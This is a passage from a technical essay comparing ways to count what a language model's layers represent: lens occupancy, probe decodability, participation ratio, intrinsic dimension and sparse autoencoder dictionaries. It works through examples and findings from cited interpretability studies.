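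An experiment that did not use the lens suggests that a change does occur about a third of the way through the network. The researchers blended the input vectors of two country names in varying proportions. In the early layers, the activation vector moved gradually from one country to the other as the blend changed. From 38% of the depth onwards, it stayed close to the first country as the blend changed, then switched abruptly to the second. This is good evidence for a real boundary, but it doesn't show that the layers before it contain nothing the model could report.

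Distance from the lens's target can distort a depth profile. In *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026), Wang and Reid studied Huginn, a model that runs the same four layers repeatedly, 16 times in their tests. Words seemed to accumulate with depth when they used lenses aimed at the ends of only four of the 16 repetitions. When they added a lens for every repetition, the count rose early and then stayed between 31 and 44 for most of the network. These figures are counts of how often certain words were active across layers and token positions, so they can't be compared with Claude's 25.

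Wang and Reid also found that in Qwen3.6-27B, related but unspoken words were absent from the first 20 of 64 layers. This matches the result for Claude, but the absence depended on the minimum weight a word needed to count as active.

The lens has other limitations that affect any count based on it. It has vectors only for single tokens, so it shows "black" when the model is representing "blackmail", and it may miss concepts that no single token expresses. It also produces an unordered set of words without showing how they relate. Gurnee and colleagues could not make sense of some of its readouts.

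Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, reports in *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* that his team reproduced the core findings on Qwen3.6-27B, although the bands of layers were less distinct and the tests on poetry and arithmetic failed. He was not convinced of every detail about the J-space's structure. The experiments he lists as replicated do not include the capacity measurements.

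### Tens of active items and thousands of readable properties

A layer can have an occupancy of 25 and a decodability count in the thousands, because occupancy counts the properties active on one input, while a decodability count includes every property that probes can distinguish across many inputs. A probe for mentions of whales passes by outputting "no" for most texts and "yes" for a few, and nothing about whales needs to be active for the "no" outputs. If a layer stores 10,000 such properties and each is present in one text in 400, the average text has 25 active properties, but all 10,000 probes could pass.

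Occupancy is therefore closer to the sparsity k in the theoretical bounds than to the number of features m. With only 25 tokens active at a time, a vocabulary of 100,000 still allows about 10¹⁰⁰ combinations.

Occupancy also leaves out everything that probes can read outside the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues built a verb-tense probe from the part of the activation vector outside the J-space. Past-tense sentences raised the probe's score by six standard deviations, while the word "past" stayed far down the lens's ranking. A decodability count would include tense, but the lens would barely show it.

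Telling the model to imagine that a text had some property, such as being in the past tense, typically produced the opposite result. The property's name rose in the lens, while the probe's output hardly changed. So a high lens score for "past" doesn't show that the text is in the past tense.

### Participation ratio and intrinsic dimension

Another approach is to treat the activation vectors from many inputs as a cloud of points and ask how many dimensions the cloud fills. The *participation ratio* measures how evenly its variance is spread over different directions. If λ₁, …, λ_d are the variances along the cloud's principal directions (the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix), then

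PR = (λ₁ + … + λ_d)² / (λ₁² + … + λ_d²).

If m directions have equal variance and the others have none, the participation ratio (PR) is m. But a few high-variance directions can dominate it. If one direction has a variance of 100 and 1,000 others have a variance of 0.1 each, PR is only about 4, even though those 1,000 directions hold half of the variance. Linear probes could still read properties from those 1,000 directions if the noise along them is small enough.

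*Evidence from fMRI Supports a Two-Phase Abstraction Process in Language Models* (2024) uses a different linear measure, the number of directions needed to explain a chosen share of the variance. In the same example, this number is 1 for a share of 50% and 801 for a share of 90%. The way linear dimension changes from layer to layer could therefore look completely different under another definition.

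*Intrinsic dimension* is the number of coordinates needed to specify a position within the cloud, even if the cloud is curved. Points spread evenly around a circle have a participation ratio of 2 but an intrinsic dimension of 1. A popular estimator, TwoNN, uses only the distances r₁ and r₂ from each point to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. If the points fill D dimensions evenly at small scales, the number of points within a distance r grows as r^D. The ratio r₁/r₂ is then below any fraction s with probability s^D. For n points, this gives the estimate

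D = n / the sum of ln(r₂/r₁) over all points.

On a flat surface, the second neighbour is typically 41% farther away than the first. In 20 dimensions, it is only 3.5% farther away.

Intrinsic dimension does not limit how many properties linear probes can read. In the sign-rank construction for inputs with one property each, all the activation vectors lie on a curve, which has an intrinsic dimension of 1. Linear probes can still read any number of properties from these vectors, given enough numerical precision.

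### Where intrinsic dimension peaks

The intrinsic dimension of language models' activations is small compared with the models' width. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) reports peaks of about 19 to 22 in six models with widths from 768 to 2,048. *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* (2025) reports values from 5 to 38 for widths from 768 to 4,096.

Researchers disagree about how the dimension changes with depth. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* finds that it rises and then falls towards the final layer. *Tracing the complexity profiles of different linguistic phenomena through the intrinsic dimension* (2026) also finds a peak in the middle layers of every model it tests, but finds another in the late layers of OLMo, Pythia and Qwen. Its measurements use the last token of 100-word passages from Wikipedia. *The Intrinsic Dimension of Prompts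 in Internal Representations of Large Language Models* (Viswanathan, Gardinazzi and colleagues, 2025) places the peak in the early to middle layers.

Some of this disagreement may come from what each point in the cloud represents. Viswanathan and colleagues use one point per token of a single prompt, while the Wikipedia study uses one point per passage. Disordered text may also affect the two kinds of cloud differently. Viswanathan and colleagues found that shuffling a prompt's tokens raised the intrinsic dimension, but *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers* (2024), which compares different inputs, found a much lower peak for random text and no peak in untrained models.

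The evidence is also mixed on whether intrinsic dimension peaks where probes do best. In *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, the peak came roughly where probes for syntax and meaning went from doing poorly to doing fairly well, near the start of the layers they can read. In the fMRI study, intrinsic dimension closely followed how well each layer predicted recordings of human brain activity, and both peaked at roughly the same layer.

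No single peak could match every property, because in many models probes read word identity least accurately around the middle layers. A higher dimension also doesn't always make a property easier to read. In the last layers of Llama models, *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* found that lower intrinsic dimension went with better performance. This is plausible because classes are easier to separate when each varies less internally, as the manifold capacity calculations showed.

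### Features from sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder lists features without any labels, which seems to make it the most direct way to count them, but the researcher sets the list's maximum length before training. Sarkar and Deka's autoencoder for Pythia-410M had room for about 33,000 features, while Gurnee and colleagues used one with a million for a middle layer of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The difference between these sizes is weak evidence of how much more Claude's layer holds.

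Such a dictionary can still show what kinds of features a layer has. At most about 15% of the features in Claude's dictionaries aligned closely with a few lens vectors, after the researchers excluded features that mainly trigger the next token. Many of the others tracked details such as the first digit of a page range in a citation.

A larger dictionary can divide the same content more finely. Suppose that a layer's activation vectors are spread evenly around a circle, and that the autoencoder can use only one feature per input. With 4 evenly spaced features, a vector can be up to 45° from the nearest one, which leaves up to 50% of its squared length unexplained. With 12 features this maximum falls to 7%, and with 100 to 0.1%. Each added feature therefore reduces the training error, although the activation vectors still form the same circle in two dimensions.
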